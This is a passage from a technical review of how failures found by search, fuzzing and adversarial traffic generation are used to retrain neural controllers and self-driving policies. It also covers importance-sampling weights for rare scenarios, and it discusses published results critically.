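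A genetic algorithm searches for these replacements by repeatedly combining and altering the best candidates so far. It uses 40 candidates and up to 10 generations, and looks for a high robustness value with little change to the original actions. The original controller resumes control after the replaced interval, and the method corrects any further violations in the same way. The corrected run then becomes training data.

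Lyu and colleagues tested two neural controllers each for cruise control, engine fuel control and a water tank. They sampled 10,000 runs per controller, corrected the failures and retrained the controller. The search usually finds several acceptable corrections, so they compared three choices: the correction that only just satisfies the specification, the one that changes the actions least, and a random one. The table shows failures in a separate test of 1,000 runs.

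| Controller | Before | Just satisfies | Smallest change | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 26 | 240 | 21 | 29 |
| Cruise control 2 | 159 | 33 | 181 | 277 |
| Fuel control 1 | 146 | 163 | 37 | 4 |
| Fuel control 2 | 145 | 81 | 185 | 97 |
| Water tank 1 | 160 | 142 | 141 | 75 |
| Water tank 2 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 19 |

For every controller, at least one choice reduced the failure rate, but 6 of the 18 retrained versions did worse than the original. The best choice varied even between two controllers for the same task, so engineers would have to try all three choices. They would then need to measure the selected version on fresh runs, because the best of several test results tends to overstate the improvement.

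Retraining made the first cruise controller much worse. Of the 10,000 runs sampled for retraining, it originally passed 9,682. After retraining on corrections that only just satisfied the specification, it passed about 7,560, so it failed at least 2,100 runs that it had passed before. Lyu and colleagues suggest that poor retraining may be responsible and recommend adjusting its settings. Inconsistent labels could also be a cause, because the search corrects each run separately and may brake early in one run and late in another that is nearly identical. A network trained on both could learn an average that is unsafe in both runs.

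The corrections also take a lot of computing time. For the second cruise controller, each one took about nine minutes, and correcting all 1,800 failures took the equivalent of 12 days on one machine. Other measures of performance mostly changed little. The second cruise controller still covered almost the same distance at a similar speed, but the second fuel controller controlled the air-fuel ratio less accurately than before.

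People can also supply the corrections. Pang and colleagues did this for a version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, that uses 45 neural networks to choose turns. They found failures by fuzzing, a software-testing method that makes small random changes to earlier test inputs and keeps the most promising results. Their program, MDPFuzz, keeps a changed starting state if it lowers the controller's total reward or leads to a sequence of states unlike earlier ones.

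The researchers labeled the actions in the failed runs by hand, then fine-tuned the networks on 13,600 frames from those runs and 13,600 from random runs. The same 12-hour search found 139 collisions before fine-tuning and 29 afterward. The average reward over 3,000 random starting states barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74, but the study does not report changes in individual cases. It also did not compare this method with fine-tuning on ordinary frames alone, and labeling by hand would be hard to repeat for a system with many thousands of failures.

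### Practicing from the failing states

Reinforcement learning needs no labels because the controller tries different actions and learns from the rewards. It is difficult to train the controller on the situations where it fails without changing its behavior in others.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, train a second, temporary controller. For each failed run, they find the first state that violates the specification and train the temporary controller from the states before it, with a reward that includes a penalty for violations. They did not let this controller override the original one in dangerous states because they expected that to reduce the reward and change the system's behavior too abruptly.

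Instead, they adjust the original controller using a modified form of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each change. For an action that worked for the temporary controller, the update calculates

r = original controller's probability of the action / temporary controller's probability of the action

and increases r until it reaches 1.2. Suppose the temporary controller brakes in some state with probability 0.5 and the original does so with probability 0.1. Then r is 0.2, and the update keeps making braking more likely until the original's probability reaches 0.6. The update uses only states from failed runs, so it should have little effect elsewhere, although all states share the same network weights.

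The tests used four small simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, walking on two legs and landing a spacecraft. Each search used Bayesian optimization with 200 runs. The table shows how many of those runs failed, and the numbers for the original controller are averages.

| Controller | Cart and pole | Pendulum | Walker | Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174 | 80 | 41 | 41 |
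| New, trained with a penalty for violations | 179 | 89 | 45 | 42 |
| Temporary controller alone | 52 | 102 | 145 | 18 |
| New, with failed runs and a penalty | 0 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| Original after refinement | 0 | 89 or 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the pendulum, the paper's table lists 89 failures after refinement, but according to the text, the search found none for any refined controller. The walker's temporary controller failed far more often than the original because it was trained only on failed runs and had not retained the original's general skill. Refinement was faster than training a new controller on both ordinary and failed runs. For the walker, refinement took 2.8 million steps, nearly all to train the temporary controller, compared with 8 million for a new controller.

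The search concentrates on failures, so these counts are not failure rates. *Supplement for Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (2021) reports that 200 random runs produced an average of about two failures for the pendulum, about two for the lander, 36 for the walker and 124 for the cart and pole. The cart and pole figure is high partly because the tests varied the pole's length and mass and the force on the cart, which were fixed during the original training. Much of the improvement on the cart and pole may therefore have come from training under the new conditions.

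The evidence on ordinary performance is indirect. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta measured how much the states visited by the refined and original controllers differed, and inferred from the small differences that the two would earn similar rewards. They did not compare the controllers' successes and failures case by case.

The method also assumes that every failed run had a safe way to reach its goal. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) drops this assumption. If the controller can stay safe but can't also reach the goal, their method trains it for safety alone, starting just before the violation. If a run starts in an unsafe state, their method flags it as irrecoverable.

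With several agents, repairing one violation can cause another. In one example, an agent moves up to avoid a dangerous square and collides with a second agent. The new method therefore penalizes violations of every specification during practice, so the first agent learns to wait for the other to pass. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) instead repairs the controller together with a safety critic, a second network that estimates how safe the controller's behavior is.

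### Replaying failures found by fuzzing

Fuzzing can supply many failures for reinforcement learning. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) combine testing with learning from demonstrations, in which a controller learns from example runs as well as its own practice.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether retraining a controller on such failures makes it more reliable. They used a two-legged walking robot that fell in 16 of 1,000 random test cases. To find more falls, they ran five fuzzing programs and a random search for 12 hours each. They counted a fall only if a second, more reliable controller could complete the same course, which excluded most unavoidable failures.

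They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the controller on the falls from each search. The training data contained 10,000 steps from failed runs and 90,000 ordinary ones. Each failed step had ten times the weight of an ordinary one, so failed steps made up just over half of the weighted data. The controller learned from these recorded steps without trying new actions in the simulator. The data therefore showed which actions had ended badly but did not necessarily include better ones for the same states.

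| Source of failures | Falls found before | Falls found after | Failures in 1,000 random cases (16 before) | Newly broken cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 4,399 | 4,044 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 | 7,203 | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 804 | 804 | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | 773 | 664 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 | 75 | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 2,418 | 1,414 | 19 | 15 |

If the published regression rate is a share of all 1,000 cases, as the last column assumes, every version fixed most of the original failures and introduced nearly as many new ones, or more. After training on QDFuzz's failures, for example, the controller still failed 4 of the 16 cases it had originally failed, and it failed 15 that it had passed before. Kang and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy on ordinary steps alone, so it is unclear how many of these changes would have happened without any failures in the training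 data. The differences in the overall failure rate are small enough to be due to chance.

Retesting each controller with only the search that supplied its training data would have missed regressions that other searches found. Training on QDFuzz's failures reduced the number of falls that QDFuzz found by 41.5%, the largest reduction for any search rerun on a controller trained on its own failures. But random search then found 15% more falls than before, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. After training on CureFuzz's failures, random search found 48% more.

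SeqDivFuzz was the only search whose failures, when used for retraining, reduced the number of falls found by every one of the six searches, by 2% to 79.5%. It had found just 85 falls, far fewer than any other search. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to SeqDivFuzz stopping runs that resemble earlier ones, which makes the training data less repetitive. Its falls came from a wider range of starting conditions than those of the other searches, but not a wider range of movements. For retraining, varied starting conditions may therefore matter more than the number of failures or the variety of ways the robot falls, though a single search is weak evidence for this.

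## Adversarial traffic scenarios for training driving policies

A driving policy is a controller for a car that must handle other road users as well as the road. Engineers can search for its failures by changing how another car moves in a recording of real traffic until the policy crashes. They then use the altered scenes as training data. The search resembles adaptive stress testing, but it starts from real traffic and usually changes a car's whole path at once.

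A traffic recording gives the position, heading and speed of every vehicle several times a second, along with a map. The simulator replays a few seconds of it while the policy drives one vehicle, the test car. Suppose another car in the recording waited at a junction while the test car went past. A program might make the waiting car, the attacker, pull out two seconds earlier. If the policy brakes in time, the program tries a different path for the attacker.

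### Realistic and avoidable crashes

An unrestricted search would produce useless crashes, such as a car sliding sideways into the test car. Many methods prevent this with a kinematic bicycle model, which calculates a car's path from its acceleration and steering. The search changes only these controls, so a real car could follow every path it produces, although the driving can still be absurd.

A learned traffic model, which is a network trained on real recordings to estimate how likely each future path is, helps to exclude absurd driving. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) builds a method called STRIVE around such a model and compares it with a search that uses only a bicycle model. STRIVE's attacking vehicles had an average acceleration of 0.98 m/s², compared with 2.00 m/s² for the search, and left the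 drivable area in 10.8% of scenes, compared with 16.5%.

Traffic models learn from recordings that contain almost no crashes, so a strong penalty for unlikely driving can prevent the search from finding any. Rempe and colleagues ran into this problem and weakened the penalty for whichever car was closest to hitting the test car, so the model constrains this attacker less than any other car in the scene.

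A realistic crash can also be unavoidable. STRIVE therefore holds the other cars' paths fixed and searches for a safe path for the test car. It found one in 86.8% of the crashes it had caused for a rule-based planner, and discarded the rest. In *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), an expert program with access to the exact state of every car could not avoid a crash in about 20% of scenes.

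*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) took a simpler approach and rejected any attack that would have hit the recorded human driver, so the human's path stays safe and can serve as the training label. But the policy is never trained on scenes in which the right response is to leave that path.

### Closed-loop adversarial training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, generate new attacks throughout training, so that the attacks keep up with the policy. CAT stands for closed-loop adversarial training. Its overall objective is

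maximize over policies [ minimum over realistic traffic of the expected total reward ]

The reward is the distance covered toward the destination, minus a penalty for a collision. The policy tries to raise this total, and the attacker tries to lower it by causing a crash.

To find an attack, CAT looks for the attacker's path that is most probable given that a collision occurs. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to

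P(path) × Σ P(run) × P(collision | path, run)

where the sum covers possible runs of the test car. P(path) comes from a traffic model, which keeps the attack realistic. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a recorded scene at random and keep its first second unchanged.
2. Use a traffic model to predict 32 possible paths for the attacker over the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
3. Retrieve the policy's last five runs in this scene, each weighted by the probability of the actions it took.
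4. Compare every path with every run. If the two cars first touch at time step k, set the collision probability to 0.99^k, because predictions become less reliable further ahead. If they never touch, set it to zero.
5. Choose the path with the highest score, let the policy drive against it, and train the policy on the result. Store the new run for later attacks.

A small example has three paths and two stored runs, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

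| Attacker's path | P(path) | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.70 | None | 0 |
| Changes lane gradually | 0.25 | Second run, at step 40 | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.669 = 0.067 |
| Cuts in sharply | 0.05 | Both runs, at step 20 | 0.05 × 1 × 0.818 = 0.041 |

CAT chooses the gradual lane change. The sharp cut-in would hit the test car in both runs, but it is only a fifth as likely.

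This calculation is fast because it reweights paths that the traffic model has already predicted. CAT took 3.3 seconds to generate an attack, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE. In 100 test scenes, a policy trained beforehand crashed in 14% of the original recordings, 66% of STRIVE's versions and 69% of CAT's. Attacks can miss because the stored runs only show how the policy reacted to earlier traffic, and it may react differently to the new path. CAT also doesn't check that the policy could have avoided the crash.

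Zhang and colleagues used 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, 400 for training and 100 for testing. They used reinforcement learning to train separate policies from scratch in four ways, then compared them. In CAT's published algorithm, every training run uses an altered scene. The rule-based alternative moves the attacker onto points along the test car's route, and the fixed alternative generates all its attacks against the recorded driver before training starts.

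| Training scenes | Ordinary scenes: crashes | Ordinary scenes: route completed | Adversarial scenes: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
| Fixed attacks | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

The policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed less often than the policy trained on original recordings, but it covered 10 percentage points less of its route in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues attribute this excessive caution to the attacks being unrealistic. CAT reduced crashes further with almost no loss of progress. The crash rate alone would not have shown this difference in progress, because a policy can also avoid crashes by barely moving.

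The adversarial test ran CAT again on each finished policy, so each faced new attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. But the attacks came from the same generator used to train the CAT policy, which may have given that policy an advantage.

### AdvSim, STRIVE and KING

AdvSim, STRIVE and KING optimize the paths directly instead of choosing from a list of predicted paths. This allows a finer search, but it takes longer or requires more knowledge of the simulator.

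AdvSim changes an attacker's starting state, acceleration and curvature to maximize the sum of three penalties: one for the plan's distance from the human driver's path, one for its collisions, and one for its traffic violations and discomfort. It treats the driving system as a black box and uses Bayesian optimization, with 75 attempts per scene. It also edits the recorded lidar data (distance measurements from laser pulses) to show the attacker in its new position and hide whatever it now blocks. AdvSim can therefore find failures that begin in perception, such as not detecting a pedestrian hidden behind a moved bus.

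STRIVE represents each car's future as a short list of numbers that its traffic model can turn into a path. It adjusts these numbers for all the cars together to minimize

Σ w × (distance to the test car)² + penalties

where the sum covers every other car and time step. The weight w is largest for the closest encounter, so the search concentrates on one likely attacker without choosing it in advance. The penalties apply to improbable driving, large changes from the recording and collisions among the other cars. Because the search needs gradients and the planner may not provide them, the traffic model includes an imitation of the planner, which STRIVE keeps adjusting to match the real one.

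KING minimizes

average distance to the nearest attacker + λ × attackers too close together + γ × attackers off the road

where λ and γ set the strength of the penalties. It calculates gradients through the bicycle model but ignores how a change in the attacker's path would alter the policy's reaction. The policy still reacts each time KING reruns the scene. With 180 seconds per scene, KING caused a crash in 82.5% of scenes, compared with 68.3% for the best search without gradients. Including the policy's reaction in the gradient lowered the figure to 75.8%, because each step took longer.

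All three studies used the generated scenes to improve a planner. The table shows collision rates before and after.

| Method | Planner | Adversarial scenes | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | Neural planner using lidar | 32.0% → 17.7% | 8.5% → 7.3% |
| STRIVE | Rule-based planner, with new settings | 68.6% → 51.4% | 4.6% → 6.0% |
| KING | Neural planner using an exact map of nearby traffic | 100% → 28.6% | 17.5% → 8.1% |

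Wang and colleagues drew 3,953 training scenes and 409 test scenes from recorded drives in North American cities. They trained an existing planner, P3, for another 10,000 steps on generated scenes, but they do not report what share of the training data these made up. A copy trained for the same number of steps on difficult real scenes had collision rates of 21.1% on adversarial scenes and 7.0% on the original scenes. Training on real scenes produced about three quarters of the improvement that generated scenes did on adversarial scenes, and slightly better results on the original scenes. These were open-loop tests of a single five-second plan.

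The STRIVE experiment tuned a rule-based planner rather than retraining a neural one. Rempe and colleagues tried many settings, such as maximum speed, and chose those with the fewest collisions on a mixture of ordinary and generated scenes from nuScenes. The new settings made ordinary driving more aggressive, raising average acceleration from 1.96 to 2.29 m/s² and causing more collisions. Rempe and colleagues then gave the planner separate settings for dangerous situations and trained a network to decide when to use them. This returned the ordinary collision rate to 4.6% and left the adversarial rate at 54.3%. Many of the remaining crashes were head-on or from behind, and no setting could prevent most of these because the planner could not change lanes.

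Hanselmann and colleagues generated about 300 avoidable crashes in the driving simulator CARLA and held out 20% of them for testing. They fine-tuned the planner on the rest, mixed with its original training data. Before fine-tuning, the planner crashed in every test scene because they had selected only scenes where it did. Fine-tuning on the original data alone reduced the crash rate to 57.1%. The attackers followed fixed paths, so even a slight change in driving style could avoid them.

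The other test for KING is more convincing. It used 82 routes through busy junctions with hand-designed hazards, so the traffic was harder than usual but not optimized against the planner. Fine-tuning on original data alone raised the collision rate on these routes from 17.5% to 19.5%, while fine-tuning on the mixture of original and generated scenes lowered it to 8.1%. Using only generated scenes lowered it to 6.1%, but the planner then completed slightly less of its routes, 91.9% compared with 94.4% for the mixture.

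KING and STRIVE designed their test attacks against the original planner, and AdvSim appears to have done the same. Without a new search for attacks on the improved planners, these results probably overstate the gain in robustness.

### Retraining against a learned adversary

An attacker can also be a policy that reacts to the test car. In *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella trained one in a simple two-lane highway simulator with two cars. Each car drove at 20 to 30 m/s and could change lane, speed up or slow down once a second. The attacker always started in front.

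The test car first learned to drive fast without colliding, and its network was then copied to create the attacker. The attacker's reward favored good driving, with a bonus for approaching the test car and another for causing a crash. The good-driving part was meant to discourage crashes that the test car could not avoid. A run ended if the test car overtook the attacker, so the attacker could not learn to ram it from behind.

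The original policy almost never crashed behind an ordinary simulated driver, but it crashed in 39% of runs behind a car that chose actions at random and in an average of 95% behind ten trained attackers. Doreste and colleagues then froze the most effective attacker and resumed training the test car against it, ten separate times. Each retrained version had a crash rate of 0.00 over 20,000 test runs.

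The retrained policy achieved this by slowing to 20 m/s and staying there. The attacker could not drive any slower, so the gap between the cars never closed. On a real road, the car in front can stop completely, and a policy that relied on this minimum speed would hit it.

Doreste and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the retrained policy, though one might also have failed in this simulator because it would have faced the same speed limit. They also did not report retesting the policy behind the ordinary driver, which would have shown whether it always drives slowly or only when the car in front behaves dangerously. They suggest reducing the collision penalty to make the policy less cautious, but they had not yet tried this.

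### Avoidable attacks and unfamiliar attackers

More recent methods address CAT's lack of an avoidability check. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates attacks that the policy can survive, and reports a crash rate of 14.8% and route completion of 77.8% in ordinary scenes. The full method also selects training scenes based on the policy's progress. It reduced the crash rate by 26% relative to ordinary adversarial training and needed 59% of the training steps to reach the same performance thresholds.

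As with the retrained walking robot, the results depend on which attacks are used in the final test. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compared policies trained with different attack generators, and each policy tended to do best against the generator it was trained with. *RCG* (2025), which bases attackers on real crashes, evaluates its policies in seven kinds of scene.

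### End-to-end driving models

End-to-end models plan a path from camera images, so altering a scene for them also requires new images. Recent studies test them on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs recorded scenes from nuScenes and adds a car on a collision course. The car is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) first checked why two such models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crashed on NeuroNCAP. In about 96% of the crashes, the model had detected the other car but failed to avoid it. The researchers therefore retrained only the part of each model that plans the path.

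Attacking the full model would have required new video at every step of the search, which would take an estimated 4,300 GPU hours even without gradients. The attack instead used a copy of the model's planning part and a small network trained to supply its inputs from the exact positions of nearby cars, so gradients could be calculated without images. To vary the attacks, the search sorted them into a grid by approach angle and time gap and kept the closest encounter in each cell.

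Seyam and colleagues then ran a second search for an escape path, which became the training label. They rejected the 15% of attacks for which no path cleared the attacker by 4 m after a one-second reaction delay. A video generator rendered 50 scenes for each model, and the search and rendering together took about 100 hours. When tested on these videos, the original SparseDrive model hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and the original DiffusionDrive model in 26. The scenes without a collision still showed the model a wider escape path, although they were not counterexamples.

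The 50 scenes were repeated to make up about 13.6% of the training data, and the rest was ordinary nuScenes driving. The table shows collision rates averaged over three training runs. The results for ordinary scenes come from an open-loop test on nuScenes.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive: NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive: ordinary | DiffusionDrive: NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive: ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
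| None (original model) | 28.0% | 0.094% | 37.5% | 0.079% |
| Recovery from small deviations | 23.8% | 0.114% | 34.7% | 0.090% |
| Scripted attackers | 17.9% | 0.116% | 34.3% | 0.095% |
| Attackers not aimed at any model | 19.1% | 0.135% | 38.8% | 0.080% |
| Attackers aimed at the other model | 15.7% | not reported | 30.8% | not reported |
| Attackers aimed at this model | 12.2% | 0.088% | 19.2% | 0.071% |

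Both models improved most when trained on attacks that targeted their own weaknesses. The difference was much larger for DiffusionDrive, which improved by 18.3 points when trained on its own scenes but only 6.7 points when trained on SparseDrive's. The attacks found for DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those for SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking.

Part of the advantage over scripted attackers came from better labels. When Seyam and colleagues labeled the scripted scenes with their own escape search, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Always using maximum braking as the label gave a rate of 33.1%. Braking works well on NeuroNCAP because it has only one attacker and no cross traffic, so an overly cautious model could also score well.

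Retraining showed little sign of harming ordinary driving in open-loop tests. Collisions fell slightly, and the average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.609 to 0.668 m for SparseDrive and from 0.574 to 0.580 m for DiffusionDrive. However, these tests do not measure how often the retrained models would brake unnecessarily when driving on their own. Open-loop and closed-loop results also differed on dangerous scenes. Retraining with attackers not aimed at any model reduced DiffusionDrive's collisions from 1.67% to 0.63% on Challenger, an open-loop benchmark with adversarial traffic, but did not improve its results on the closed-loop benchmark NeuroNCAP.

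In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) generated attacks without targeting a particular model. They reconstructed 53 nuScenes scenes in 3D and put one of the recorded cars on a collision course with the test car. A path-planning program calculated the attack and a matching escape by steering or braking. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a feasible attack. They selected a varied set, removed faulty scenes, and used 100 of the remaining 188 for training. These supplied 48% of the training frames, and 100 ordinary scenes supplied the rest.

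| Model | NeuroNCAP collisions | Ordinary scenes: distance from human path at 3 s | Ordinary scenes: collisions at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, before | 66.7% | 1.77 m | 1.01% |
| UniAD, after | 65.2% | 1.73 m | 0.96% |
| SparseDrive, before | 52.7% | 0.95 m | 0.23% |
| SparseDrive, after | 28.2% | 1.62 m | 0.34% |

SparseDrive's starting rate is almost twice the one that Seyam and colleagues measured on the same benchmark, so the final rates in the two studies are not comparable.

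UniAD barely improved in closed loop, although its open-loop collision rate on 20 held-out generated scenes had fallen from 9.6% to 3.6%. It hit fewer stationary cars but slightly more oncoming and crossing ones. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that the two models' results differ because of how they plan. SparseDrive bases its plans on a set of standard paths, to which the researchers added nine evasive ones. Adding these paths without the training raised its collision rate to 57.0%, so SparseDrive needed the training to use them well.

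They did not fine-tune SparseDrive on the ordinary scenes alone for comparison. Such fine-tuning accounted for much of the apparent gain on KING's own test scenes. They kept the version from the second of five passes through the data because it had the best closed-loop performance. If they measured that performance on NeuroNCAP, the final rate of 28.2% is somewhat optimistic.

SparseDrive became worse at ordinary driving: its plans ended 1.62 m from the human driver's position after three seconds, up from 0.95 m. The high share of emergencies in its training data may explain this, since Seyam and colleagues used a much smaller share and saw a much smaller change. The added evasive paths could also have contributed. Retraining with several different shares, with and without those paths, would separate the two effects.

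## Weighting training scenarios by probability and difficulty

SparseDrive became worse at ordinary driving after training on a dataset in which emergencies made up 48% of the frames. Emergencies are far rarer in real traffic, but a dataset that matched their real frequency would contain almost none. Importance sampling, which engineers also use to estimate failure rates, is a compromise that samples dangerous scenarios often but gives each one less weight in training.

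### The weighted loss

A loss L(x) measures how badly a policy does in scenario x, and training adjusts the network to lower the average loss. If p(x) is the probability of the scenario in real traffic, the average to minimize is

Σ p(x) × L(x)

Now suppose that training draws its scenarios from a different distribution, q, which favors failures. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

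Σ p(x) × L(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × L(x)

The right-hand side is the average of (p/q) × L over scenarios drawn from q. Training can therefore draw from q, multiply each loss by p/q and still minimize the average loss in real traffic. This works only if q gives some probability to every scenario that matters, because weights apply only to scenarios that training draws.

Suppose a policy is driving a car past a side road where another car is waiting. In real traffic, the other car pulls out once in 1,000 times, but in training it pulls out half the time. The weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 when the other car pulls out and 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998 when it waits. If the policy always keeps its speed, the loss is 0 when the other car waits and 100 when it pulls out and the two collide.

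| | Loss if the other car waits | Loss if it pulls out | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 9.99 |
| Half pull out, with weights | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Half pull out, without weights | 0 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |

The weights preserve the average of 0.1 and reduce the variance by a factor of 999. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 100,000 runs in real traffic but only 100 weighted runs.

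The same weights can also add noise. Suppose the policy learns to slow down at every side road, which gives a loss of 1 whatever the other car does. Losses sampled from real traffic then have zero variance, but the weighted losses are 1.998 and 0.002, with a variance of about 1. A distribution that reduces noise while the rare scenario causes most of the loss can therefore add noise once the policy handles that scenario, so engineers need to keep updating the distribution.

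### Keeping or dropping the weights

With weights, the average loss is 0.1 for keeping speed and 1 for slowing down, so training favors keeping speed. Without weights, the averages are 50 and 1, so training favors slowing down. Dropping the weights makes losses in the rare scenario count 999 times as much, relative to losses in the ordinary one.

Engineers therefore have to choose an objective. Keeping the weights preserves the original objective, including any mistakes in it. If a loss of 100 understates the harm of a collision, the weighted objective still favors a policy that crashes once in 1,000 encounters. Dropping the weights puts more emphasis on rare cases, but it can distort ordinary behavior, in this example by making the car slow down at every side road. As a compromise, engineers can raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. They can also set priorities directly by weighting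 each error by the harm it causes.

The conflict disappears if the policy can tell the two situations apart in time. If the other car's wheels start to turn early enough, a large enough network can learn to slow down only when they turn, which is the best response under both objectives. The scenario weights then mainly affect how quickly training finds this response. Distortion is most likely when dangerous and ordinary scenes look the same until it is too late, or when the network is too small to treat them differently.

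### Learning from critical moments

A traffic scenario can last hundreds of time steps, and its weight is the product of the weights at every step, so scenario weights can vary enormously. If the squared weight averages 1.1 at each of 100 independent steps, the scenario's squared weight averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, avoided this problem by changing the behavior of surrounding cars as little as possible. In their simulator, these cars behave naturally most of the time, which gives a weight of 1. Only one car at a time, and only at selected moments, has a different probability of making a dangerous maneuver, which a neural network learns by reinforcement learning.

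Ordinary reinforcement learning does poorly at this task because almost every step is uneventful, a problem that Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, discuss more generally. Dense reinforcement learning discards every step at which the choice of action makes no difference to the expected outcome. The reason this is safe lies in how the policy gradient, the direction in which training changes the network, combines the actions. It multiplies each action's value by the change in that action's probability. If every action has the same value v, the average contribution of the step is

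v × Σ (change in probability) = 0

because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Individual samples from such a step are not zero, however, so they add only noise. Feng and colleagues proved that discarding these steps leaves the average gradient unchanged and never increases its variance. If 1% of steps remain, the variance falls to 1% or less, under an assumption that they consider valid early in training.

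In one experiment, researchers trained the eight cars nearest a test car on a three-lane highway to make it crash. The dense version of the learning algorithm discarded 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. It learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm without this filter made no progress.

In practice, the filter has to be approximate. Feng and colleagues used an upper estimate of the probability of a crash within a short time, such as one second. That may suit the sudden maneuvers of surrounding cars, but training the test car could require a longer horizon. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop, so a one-second filter could discard the moment when it should have started braking.

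### From testing vehicles to training them

Feng and colleagues trained the traffic around the vehicle and left training the vehicle itself for future work. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) also used dense reinforcement learning for testing. In July 2024, the same Michigan laboratory released code for training vehicles, titled *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"*.

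A later University of Michigan study, which builds on the university's earlier work on rare events, trained a vehicle on both crashes and near misses. University of Michigan Engineering's announcement, *Self-driving cars* (2026), reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the Mcity test track. Mcity director Henry Liu describes a "seesaw problem" in which another side of a problem, or an entirely new problem, appears after training to fix the first one. The announcement gives neither crash rates nor the training method used for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on near misses.

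Near misses are likely to be useful in training. Liu notes that they occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing and that, unlike crashes, they show the vehicle getting through a dangerous situation. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that crashes alone are too few to locate the boundary between safe and dangerous driving precisely, and that near misses supply more examples close to it. But a near miss is not always a good example to imitate, since an earlier response might have avoided the danger.

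### Weights at intersections and roundabouts

In *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments*, Arief, Timmerman and colleagues (2024) used the weights to train the vehicle directly. Their simulated car had to get through T-intersections and roundabouts without colliding or running out of time. A single number set how aggressively the other drivers behaved, from −1 for the most aggressive to 3 for the gentlest. They analyzed recordings from junctions in and near Aachen, Germany, to find out how common each value is in real traffic.

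Their method trains the car, then uses the cross-entropy method to find the drivers it handles worst. It adds a normal distribution centered on those drivers to the training mixture and trains the car again, multiplying each reward by p/q. At the intersections, the first distribution was centered on −0.12, the second on 2.14 and the third on 0.81, so the search moved to gentle drivers after the car had trained with aggressive ones. Weighting the three distributions equally kept the aggressive drivers in the mixture.

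| Drivers in training | Weights | Intersection collisions | Intersection timeouts | Roundabout collisions | Roundabout timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types equally likely | No | 23% | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| All types equally likely | Yes | 13% | 2% | 18% | 7% |
| As in real traffic | Not needed | 8% | 10% | 3% | 16% |
| Chosen by search, round 1 | Yes | 11% | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Chosen by search, round 2 | Yes | 8% | 3% | 12% | 10% |
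| Chosen by search, round 3 | Yes | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% |

The first two versions differ only in their scenario weights. Adding the weights reduced the collision rate at intersections by 10 percentage points but increased it at roundabouts by 3. In a separate test with an invented traffic distribution, the weights reduced the collision rate from 33% to 11%.

By the third round, the full method had the best results at intersections. At roundabouts, the car trained on the real distribution collided in 3% of runs, compared with 8% for the full method, but ran out of time twice as often. Arief and colleagues argue that safety matters more than finishing quickly, and by that standard the simpler method did better at roundabouts.

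They did not test the search without weights, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed to the full method. The method also removes scenarios the car still can't learn after a few rounds. This avoids wasting training on unavoidable crashes, but the weighted average no longer covers all of real traffic.

### Choosing recorded scenes by difficulty

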